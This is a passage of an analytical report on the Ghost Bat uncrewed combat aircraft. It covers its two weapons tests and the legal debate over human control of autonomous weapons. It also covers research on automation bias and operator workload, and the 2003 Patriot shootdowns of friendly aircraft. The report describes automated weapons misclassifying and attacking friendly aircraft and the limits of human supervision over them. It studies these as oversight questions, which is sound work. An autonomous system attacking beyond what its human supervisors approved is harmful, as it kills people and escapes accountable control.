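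The aircraft therefore chose its route and release position before anyone gave it permission to attack. That choice can matter legally as well as tactically. A bomb gliding in from the north might pass over a village and could land there if it fell short, while the same bomb from the south might pass over empty fields. The person who approves the attack needs to know about the approach as well as the target. Boeing did not say whether its operator saw the planned path or could have rejected the release position and asked for another.

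Boeing did not describe the target, the height and distance of the release, or where the bomb landed. It said the aircraft "successfully employed" the weapon against the target, which most readers will take to mean a hit. An inert bomb can still test accuracy, because engineers can measure how far it lands from the aim point.

This test relied less on other aircraft than the missile shot did, but it may also have demanded less of the Ghost Bat's sensors. A GBU-39/B needs coordinates, which someone can enter before take-off, so the aircraft might have completed the test without detecting what was at the target. In a war, a bomb used this way could reach the correct coordinates and hit a vehicle that had parked there a minute earlier.

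### Who decided what

The table compares the two weapons tests, using the accounts from Boeing, TWZ, and Newdick and Rogoway.

| Decision | Missile shot, Woomera, 8 December 2025 | Bomb release, Point Mugu, announced 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | People, with commands to take off, patrol and intercept | Boeing did not describe the commands |
| Finding or designating the target | The Super Hornet found and tracked it | Boeing did not say who designated it |
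| Choosing the route and firing position | The Ghost Bat, after the order to intercept | The Ghost Bat |
| Authorising the attack | The custodian on the E-7A | A Boeing operator on the ground |
| Choosing the moment of release | The Ghost Bat, once within firing parameters | Unclear, but after authorisation |
| Reported result | Missile destroyed the target drone | Inert bomb released; Boeing gave no accuracy figure |

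The custodian authorised the attack from the air in one test, and the operator did so from the ground in the other. This is decent evidence that human authorisation works technically from either place. The missile shot also shows that people can keep the decision to attack without constantly instructing the aircraft.

### What two weapons tests leave unanswered

Authorisation came before release both times, but this doesn't show that the aircraft needed authorisation to fire. To establish that, testers would have to put an armed Ghost Bat in a firing position and check that it held fire when they refused permission, and also when they gave permission and then withdrew it. Boeing and the RAAF may well have done this in simulation or rehearsal, since it would be reckless to load a live missile without some assurance of this kind. But the public accounts describe only cases in which the person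 gave permission.

Approving an attack was also unusually easy in the tests. Each target was on a military range for the Ghost Bat to attack, and the people involved knew this in advance. Nobody had to work out whether a contact was a bomber or an airliner, or weigh the value of a strike against the risk to a nearby house. The operators practised the procedure for approving an attack but needed hardly any of the judgement that distinction and proportionality require.

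Neither announcement mentions jamming or a lost link. The "simulated threats" at Point Mugu could have included jammers, but Boeing said only that the aircraft reduced its exposure to the threats. The conditional command at Woomera makes this gap more important. The link could fail just after the custodian had told the aircraft to fire as soon as it was within parameters. If the custodian then learned that the contact was friendly, the aircraft would probably still attack unless it broke off by itself. This could be tested safely with an inert missile.

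Error rates are still harder to establish from these tests. Even if the missile shot and the bomb release had been two runs of the same test, two successes would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a system that fails as much as 78 per cent of the time. Such a system would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. The Ghost Bat is surely much more reliable than that, but the evidence has to come from other sources.

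Testers would need about 300 independent trials without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that an aircraft misidentifies fewer than one target in 100. Those trials would also have to resemble real missions, including bad weather and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, reports that Ghost Bats had flown more than 150 test sorties by June 2026. Many of those flights would have tested handling, engines or communications, so they can't count as 150 trials of target recognition. The public evidence on the two weapons tests does not show the Ghost Bat identifying any target by itself.

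The simulated hours could fill part of this gap. If Boeing ran thousands of simulated intercepts with airliners, friendly fighters and decoys in the sky, it could estimate how often the software makes mistakes, then use a smaller number of real flights to check the simulation's accuracy. Boeing has published the number of simulated hours but no error rate from them.

Even good results would apply fully only to the version tested. The RAAF plans to begin service with Block 2 aircraft, and Vasile reports that Block 3 will have more operational autonomy. Customers will also be able to tailor the software. If a customer changed the aircraft's firing parameters or its response to a lost link, a successful test at Woomera in 2025 would be a poor guide to how that customer's aircraft would behave.

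## What legal scholars and rights bodies make of the argument

A person approved the attack in both of the Ghost Bat's weapons tests, so the tests can't show whether the aircraft could lawfully attack without approval. Under Australia's argument at the UN, it could lawfully do so in some cases if people had set strict enough limits beforehand.

Most critics accept some of the argument but disagree with Australia about how early people can make these judgements, how well the machine has to perform, who is answerable when it fails, and whether the system of control adds anything to normal military practice.

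### Can people judge an attack before launch?

In March, the ICRC (2026) argued that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". In its view, people must determine whether the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute" are lawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement.

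Planning happens before launch, so the ICRC's wording leaves room for decisions made at that stage. "Context-specific" is harder for Australia to satisfy. An engineer in Melbourne who programs a Ghost Bat to recognise bombers isn't judging a particular attack, though a commander who checks the air traffic and then sends the aircraft to a particular stretch of sea on a given night might be judging one.

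*Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, takes the stricter view that the user must have control at the point of use, including during a specific attack, and that earlier human input "cannot substitute for this control in use". Militaries may therefore have to design autonomous weapons to work at human speed. If this is right, Australia can't use thorough testing to make up for the absence of a person during an attack.

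In its 2024 submission to Parliament, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23*, the Australian Human Rights Commission accepts that controls should cover a weapon's whole life. But it wants them to focus significantly on the weapon's operation, with an informed human in the loop whenever Australian forces use autonomous weapons. It wants to ban lethal technology that can't work this way, and it objects that Australia seems to resist any requirement for a human to make "trigger-pull" decisions.

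Defenders of the system of control can reply that a decision made in advance can still be specific. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way for people to take moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. Devitt expects these people to learn how a weapon behaves in exercises, trials and operations, so that they can be confident it will identify legitimate targets. The name resembles that of the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what treatment to accept if they later can't speak for themselves. Advance care directives tend to work well in situations the patient foresaw and much less well in others.

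Limits on target type, area and duration are supposed to keep a weapon within the situations its commander foresaw. Suppose a commander wants a Ghost Bat to attack one type of bomber inside a 100 km square of sea without further approval. The limit on target type mostly helps distinguish military targets from civilians, and the limit on area keeps wreckage away from houses. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. An airliner flies about 15 km a minute, so one almost 300 km outside the square could enter it before a 20-minute order expires. The commander needs to know about traffic far beyond the square or set a shorter time limit.

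The Canberra Working Group, a group of scholars and practitioners independent of any government, met in April 2019, a month after Australia submitted its paper. Its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* state that the greater the risk of harm, the more immediate a commander's authorisation generally has to be. A weapon should operate autonomously only while the risk stays below the point at which harm is reasonably foreseeable. So a commander might authorise attacks over empty ocean an hour ahead, but approve them one at a time near an air corridor. This is probably the best answer to the objection about timing, although it relies on commanders to judge the risk honestly when they are under pressure to act.

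The duty to call off an attack is harder to carry out in advance. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. If nobody is watching, this may never become apparent. Pilots can't recall an unguided bomb either, but they choose the particular target shortly before releasing it. A Ghost Bat with a general order might choose its target 19 minutes after the last human decision.

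*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgement before deployment. It still argues for a minimum of human agency in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Despite the argument about timing, the ICRC's proposals overlap with Australia's. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel stressed in August that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The ICRC wants to ban those that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. For the others, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These limits are close to the weapon use parameters in Australia's system of control, but a treaty would make them compulsory.

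The ICRC (2026) also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as bombers, which are military whatever they are doing. This would rule out targets such as bridges, which become military objectives only because of their location or use, and so would remove many of the judgements that are hardest to make in advance.

It would also rule out some attacks that Rob McLaughlin, an Australian expert on the law of the sea, thinks a machine might handle. In *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a conference presentation, McLaughlin (2021) gives the example of a passenger liner that an enemy has turned into a troop transport. The number of ships is finite, so a database could record the change in status. A database would work less well for an airliner that carried soldiers in the morning and tourists in the afternoon.

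McLaughlin suggests that the key legal issue is whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants, not whether there is "meaningful human control". McLaughlin considers the air and the sea good places to start because there are fewer civilians, the objects are larger, and proportionality matters less if the effects stay away from civilians. This argument is reasonable for the Ghost Bat's missile over open water, but much weaker for its bomb, which the RAAF might use against a vehicle on a public road.

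### How good does the machine have to be?

McLaughlin's test requires someone to decide how reliably a weapon must distinguish its targets. Sanders's main criticism of the system of control is that it names the stages without setting such standards. She wants Australia to decide which rules depend too much on context for software to apply, and which decisions a person must make in real time. Without a standard for reliability, a lawyer told that a Ghost Bat identified bombers correctly 99 per cent of the time couldn't tell whether that was good enough.

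Sanders also asks how the risks accepted at each stage add up. Suppose officials at each of the nine stages accept a 1 per cent chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent and nobody catches anyone else's, the chance of at least one is nearly 9 per cent. Officials who each consider their own decision cautious might together accept a risk that none of them would have approved. In a good system, later stages would catch many of the errors, but Australia would have to show that they do.

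Matilda Byrne, who coordinates the Australian Stop Killer Robots campaign at SafeGround, similarly objects in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (2026) that the framework doesn't address requirements for human control in the design and use of weapons. This is slightly unfair, since the stages cover both design and use, but Australia set no minimum for human control in either. Byrne concludes that Australia should support a treaty, whereas Sanders calls the system "a useful scaffold" to which Australia can add legal standards.

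The scaffold defence is reasonable if Australia does add standards that a weapon must meet. Sanders wrote in April 2024, and the Defence policy of March 2026 still contained no acceptable error rate. Australia has held international meetings on legal reviews, twice in Sydney and then in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a report on the Geneva meeting, gives its aim as improving reviews through "the voluntary sharing of national practices". Governments can learn a lot from each other's procedures this way without agreeing on what a weapon has to achieve to pass.

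Supporters of new rules haven't set a pass mark either. The most detailed attempt is Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by a British campaign group that took its name from the treaty provision. It gives reviewers a list of things to check, including these:

- whether the sensor data that the weapon treats as the sign of a target could also match civilian objects or people

- whether a commander can know enough about where and when the weapon might use force

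- whether circumstances could change during that time and make an attack unlawful

- what the weapon reports back, and whether the commander can change its instructions or turn it off

The group notes that these tests affect one another. For example, a weapon that attacks anything shaped like a military aircraft would need tighter limits on area and time than one that attacks a single type of bomber. The group deliberately does not specify the point at which control becomes insufficient, so two honest reviewers could use its list and reach different conclusions.

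They could also disagree about what to test. McLaughlin asks which "bits" of an autonomous system a legal review should cover. In the missile test at Woomera, where a Super Hornet found the target, a review of the Ghost Bat alone would have missed any error in the Super Hornet's tracking data. The campaign group proposes reviewing the connected parts as one system, and repeating the review if an armed drone starts taking instructions to fire from a computer instead of a person.

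Another possible standard is that a machine should do at least as well as a person. The Canberra Working Group thinks militaries should pursue autonomy either to make decisions faster without lowering their quality, or to achieve an outcome when other forms of control are unavailable. Bo (2025) rejects the common claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than humans, and considers the comparison itself flawed. Comparing a Ghost Bat supported by two crewed aircraft with an unsupported pilot would certainly be misleading.

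Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, support legal controls across a system's whole life but don't think a legal review is enough. They argue that Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed one. They think the problem was how people used the systems, which produced huge numbers of targets very quickly. They also doubt that engineers can build proportionality safeguards into software, and want people to keep the authority to override the AI's recommendations.

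Assaad and Dorsey also warn of "intention creep". Project Maven, an American system, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Australia changed the Ghost Bat's role more openly, but any standard officials set for a surveillance aircraft would be of little use for one that drops bombs.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

Suppose a Ghost Bat ordered to attack bombers shoots down an airliner. An engineer wrote the software that misidentified the airliner, a tester accepted the error rate, a lawyer approved the Ghost Bat for use over the sea, and a commander chose the area. Each of them may have acted reasonably. Sanders worries that people in such a long chain will assume legal compliance is "someone else's problem".

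The Human Rights Commission said the result could be a "responsibility vacuum". It found that programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and political leaders might be liable, but that it was unclear who would be. Commanders are the most obvious candidates because they already answer for human subordinates, but the commission doubted they would understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable.

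Rain Liivoja answered in Parliament that the state would still be responsible, even if no individual was. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about autonomous cyber weapons. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, whether a person or a machine carried out the final step. Australia therefore couldn't avoid responsibility for the airliner by blaming the software.

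According to the Parliament of Australia chapter, the subcommittee agreed that state responsibility would still apply. The state would therefore owe any reparations. But the commission was concerned about individual responsibility, and a state can pay compensation without disciplining anyone in its air force.

Malik and colleagues show why the individual gap is harder to close. In the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes only if available information put them on notice. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. By that standard, a commander who knew that a Ghost Bat misidentified one aircraft in 500 probably wouldn't be liable for the airliner. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who "should have known", but a machine that acts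 within seconds may give its commander no warning before the harm.

This is awkward for the system of control because the earlier people make their decisions, the less they know about any particular attack and the more easily they can deny responsibility for it. But a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible, whichever weapon is used. The responsibility vacuum is limited to attacks that nobody meant to be unlawful, and a pilot who makes an honest and reasonable mistake usually isn't a war criminal either. Bo disputes that such gaps are inevitable for either kind of mistake.

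In an article that Asia Times republished, Zena Assaad argues that a long chain of human decisions makes responsibility clearer. Assaad describes a system's life cycle as "a chain of responsibility with clear intervention points", because people make conscious decisions at every stage. Assaad compares this with Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, where the fault lay with the government, not the computer. But Robodebt also shows that responsibility can be hard to trace, because although people designed and approved the scheme, it took a royal commission to establish who had done what.

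Research on how militaries already work supports part of Assaad's case. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and drone swarms, draws on Ekelhof's 2019 finding that no single person fully controls an attack, even without autonomous weapons. It proposes matching each person's responsibility to their actual ability and authority, and supporting this with mission logs and records of interventions. An E-7A custodian with five seconds to approve a shot would then answer for ignoring a warning on the display, but not for a fault in software that someone else had certified. Defence's Accountable Officers could take responsibility for the certification, although the policy that created them doesn't make them criminally liable.

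The custodian would still need to know what the law requires in those five seconds. An Australian Army officer writes on The Cove that Australia has not published a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations. These commanders have to take responsibility for advice from systems they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

The article compares the wording that Australia's partners use. It quotes the United Kingdom's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", along with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the Pentagon has apparently dropped. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. None of these phrases specifies how much checking by a commander is enough.

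The article falls back on existing law. A court would ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and deal with breaches by people under their command. To make these standards usable, the author suggests five questions for a legal officer to ask before a strike. One is whether the commander can tell, from evidence independent of the AI, that the target is lawful. Another is whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard a partner's software follows.

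At Woomera, the Super Hornet's crew might have provided some independent evidence. A custodian who saw only a fused picture from several Ghost Bats would have trouble answering the first question honestly. The article proposes these questions for units to try out, so a court could not yet enforce them as a duty.

To add scrutiny from outside the military, Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The body could then question the officials who had reviewed the decision. Malik and colleagues examined six such bodies, including Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. A similar rule for armed aircraft would give Parliament a record of who had allowed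 attacks that were not individually approved, but Australia might have to change the law first.

### Does the chain add any control?

Sanders calls the system of control "nothing novel" and sees this as both a strength and a weakness. The people who carry it out already understand it, and it needs few extra resources. But a government could adopt it superficially, by attaching a new name to its usual process without examining the problems that autonomy creates.

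The Canberra Working Group's comparison of pre-flight checks shows that the formal changes might be small. Before a crewed bomber or a remotely piloted aircraft flies, staff check the engine, fuel, weapons, weather and intelligence, and an authorising officer signs the aircraft out to its captain. For an autonomous aircraft, the group keeps nearly all of these checks and adds two: programming the limits of the operation, including the criteria for attacking, and confirming that the backup systems work.

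No captain signs for the autonomous aircraft, so this addition is larger than it looks on paper. The engagement criteria have to replace decisions a captain would have made during the mission, and the authorising officer becomes responsible for making sure all the checks have happened. The Ghost Bat currently has a custodian, whose role is closer to a captain's. If the RAAF ever let it attack without approval, an ordinary sign-out procedure would have to do far more than it does now.

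Critics suspect that Australia likes the familiar process because it requires little. SafeGround reported that at UN talks in September 2021, the Australian delegation made constructive suggestions on minor points but rejected proposals to set out limits on autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that Australia often promotes the benefits of military technology and seems less interested in explaining what officials call "potential" risks.

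McLaughlin defends Australia's caution, arguing that existing law can deal with autonomous weapons for now, though it may eventually be unable to deal with advanced machine learning. An early and complete ban might have unintended effects. States banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, for example, but some police forces now consider them essential because they reduce the risk to bystanders. McLaughlin would rather consider prohibitions for particular settings, such as cities. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC and SafeGround don't propose that.

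The campaign group Article 36 had already suggested a compromise in 2017. States would accept a new duty to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks, and use their existing legal reviews to check that each weapon allowed it. Australia could keep its nine stages, but a weapon that scored well in every test could still fail its review because it left too little human control. Australia has not published an example of a weapon that it rejected or restricted because of the system of control. Such an example would be better evidence that the system adds something than a description of its stages.

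Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, appeared to move closer to the critics in September 2025. In a speech to the UN Security Council that Byrne quotes, Wong said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Assaad replied that the people who choose to use targeting systems make such decisions, not the systems themselves. On that view, a commander could order a Ghost Bat to attack any bomber in a block of airspace without delegating the decision. Human Rights Watch would say that the commander had delegated it, because it regards the use of any weapon without meaningful human control as delegation. Wong's statement would limit how the RAAF can use the Ghost Bat only if the government explained which meaning of delegation it accepts.

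## What research says about people supervising armed machines

A person who approves every attack can still leave most of the decision to a machine by accepting whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes acting on wrong advice and missing a problem because no alarm went off. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A Ghost Bat custodian with automation bias might approve a shot at an airliner that the software had labelled a bomber, while one with algorithm aversion might hold fire on an approaching bomber that the software had correctly identified.

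Some of the research on these mistakes comes from experiments in which researchers control the advice people receive, and some comes from official investigations of weapons that shot down friendly aircraft. None of the research involves the Ghost Bat.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment that resembles part of a custodian's job. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an identical survey in nine countries in 2022. Each trial went like this:

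1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail.

2. In most trials, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

3. The participant kept the original answer or changed it.

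On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

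The civilians showed more automation bias than the cadets, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. During practice, the civilians got 52 per cent right, which is close to chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the AI was right in only about half the trials, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, which isn't algorithm aversion.

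The experiment applies only partly to a custodian. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the cadets looked at each aircraft and judged it for themselves before they got any advice. In the missile test at Woomera, the custodian worked with a track supplied by another aircraft. Someone who sees only a labelled symbol on a screen has much less information to check the label against.

The AI was also wrong far more often than a well-tested weapon should be, but the results may not overstate the risk. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for Australia's system of control, because better design and testing are likely to make the person at the end of the process check less carefully.

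Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. So it may be worth telling custodians how the software performed in tests, provided the information is accurate.

Experienced operators can over-rely on software too. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight. Six of the eight pilots who received an AI recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Because the groups were small, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a 39-fold increase, so the study is better evidence that pilots can make this mistake than of how often they make it.

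### When the only choice is to approve or refuse

A custodian may get a single proposed attack and a few seconds to respond. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied a similar situation with a simulated delivery drone. Their 274 participants watched the drone run into ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to respond to each. The screen showed six actions, but the software could block some as unsafe, so each participant had six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject them all.

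People with one available action decided faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because the software always left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had been given one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of available actions accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how responsible people felt, based on a standard calculation from the published test statistic.

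Participants who were given one option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Custodians might refuse more often, because refusing a shot keeps the missile on the aircraft, whereas refusing in the study did nothing to save the drone. The finding about responsibility probably applies better to custodians. It suggests giving them a useful alternative to yes or no, such as sending the Ghost Bat for a closer look.

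### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Checking a target takes time, and a custodian with several aircraft has less of it for each. Researchers estimate the maximum number of vehicles one person can manage with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a new display for controlling groups of drones, describes a version based on how long a drone stays active and how long the operator spends on it. Another version also allows for delays:

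fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Waiting time is how long it then needs attention before the operator gets to it, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with it.

Suppose a Ghost Bat can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the custodian can attend to three others, for a total of four. If each aircraft also waits 10 seconds for attention, it takes up 30 seconds, so the custodian can attend to only two others, for a total of three.

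The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- All the aircraft need attention equally often and for equally long.

- Their requests are spread out evenly.

- The operator can switch between aircraft without losing track of what each is doing.

- The operator has no other job.

The assumption that requests are evenly spread is particularly doubtful in combat, where several aircraft may detect the same enemy formation at once. If four Ghost Bats sent requests for permission together and the operator took 20 seconds over each, the last request would wait a minute before the operator started on it.

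In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people recruited online monitored several small drones and rated their workload out of 100. The median rating was 66 and 72.5 in the two simpler scenarios, and about 85 when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded incorrectly.

Fan-out also doesn't measure the quality of a decision. If the custodian spent 5 seconds on each aircraft instead of 20, the formula without waiting time would give 13 aircraft instead of four, but the custodian would have a quarter of the time to notice an airliner. A low fan-out is therefore a good reason to give someone fewer aircraft, but a high one doesn't show that they can supervise attacks properly.

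With the illustrative times above, a full-time custodian could just about manage three uncrewed aircraft, the minimum that Conroy, the defence industry minister, wants for each crewed one. A fighter pilot, who would also be flying a jet, would have less time to supervise them.

A realistic estimate would need times measured in missions where things go wrong. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) included bad weather and unexpected crewed aircraft in their study of people supervising delivery drones, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. Tests of custodians would need similar surprises, plus an enemy trying to confuse them.

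### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based American air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They followed their rules of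 engagement and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

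People had already made mistakes at most of the stages in Australia's system of control:

- *Design.* The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

- *Testing.* According to Hawley, tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach the crews' training.

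- *Training.* Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had little practice at recognising false alarms.

- *Deployment.* The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes.

- *Rules of engagement.* The rules let the crew fire in self-defence without enough protection for a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

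The Tornado's own IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode, Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired automatically. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

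The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the US military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Having people in three places therefore didn't provide three effective checks. A Ghost Bat custodian, an E-7A commander and a fighter crew could also agree on a wrong identification if they all relied on the same fused picture.

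The launcher order is also relevant to the last of the four commands at Woomera, which told the Ghost Bat to fire once it was within parameters. A custodian has to know which command permits the aircraft to fire, and whether anything they do later could trigger the shot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles in Iraq and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have faced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the alarms would have been false, even though the error rate would have looked excellent in a test report.

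Unlike Patriot, the Ghost Bat can move closer to identify a target, and its custodian may have more time than a crew that thinks a missile is about to hit it. But both systems depend on software to classify objects and on networks to share the results. The Australian Army has similar concerns about its new air defence system, NASAMS. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* applies the Tornado case to NASAMS because its automation resembles Patriot's.

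### Earlier limits or a final check?

The Tornado case supports Australia's argument that control depends on much more than the person who fires. That person was present and followed the rules, but the Tornado was still shot down. Narrower software criteria or better communications might well have prevented this without relying on a frightened crew to make the right decision in seconds.

But the case also shows why critics want a final check. Designers, testers, trainers and commanders all left weaknesses that the next people in the chain failed to correct. A crew trained to doubt the software and given a better picture of the airspace might have waited long enough to save the Tornado.

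These failures were connected. The crew's training failed to correct the software's mistakes and also taught people to trust the software, which weakened the final check. This makes it risky to let more control at one stage compensate for less at another. If the RAAF relied on good test results to justify less supervision, it would need to know that the tests covered the mistakes a supervisor would otherwise catch.

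People can also make things worse. In 1988, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American Super Hornets returning to their carrier and destroyed one. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's friend-or-foe identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, and that its captain poorly understood the situation. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible for the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

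*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and human supervision. Australia's nine stages can include all three. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases suggest that supervision adds little unless the supervisor has information from outside the software and enough time to use it.

### Do better displays and training help?

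The evidence that software can help its supervisors by explaining its recommendations is disappointing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Puscas warns that displays designed to explain AI can also make a weapon more complicated to supervise.

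Simpler changes may do more. In the 2021 drone-monitoring study, showing each event next to the drone's response helped people follow what was happening. *Beyond Recommendations* also tested two other forms of AI support. Four of the eight pilots chose Hanover with one form and three with the other, compared with six who got a direct recommendation. The groups were too small to show that either form was better. Removing recommendations also doesn't remove all bias, because what the display highlighted in red could still influence pilots.

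Designers could also make operators pause and think before they decide. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists this among the proposed remedies but notes that researchers have mostly studied such measures in low-risk settings. In the fan-out example, a pause that added 10 seconds to each interaction would reduce the number of aircraft per custodian from four to three, even with no waiting. The pause may be worthwhile before a missile shot, but not before every change of course.

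The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training works, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to become cadets. The US Army's experience with Patriot is less encouraging. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its courses and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley reports that mistaken shootings were still far too common in a later test of upgraded Patriot software, though the unit involved had been poorly trained, so it wasn't a fair test of better training. But a decade later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army hadn't made the training much longer, and it moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

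The RAAF could test its custodians before the Ghost Bat enters service. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI's output to see whether military operators catch them. In a simulator, instructors could label an airliner as a bomber and record how many custodians approved the shot. They would also need to include correctly labelled bombers, because a custodian who refused every shot would otherwise appear to catch every mistake.

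## One Ghost Bat attack followed through the nine stages

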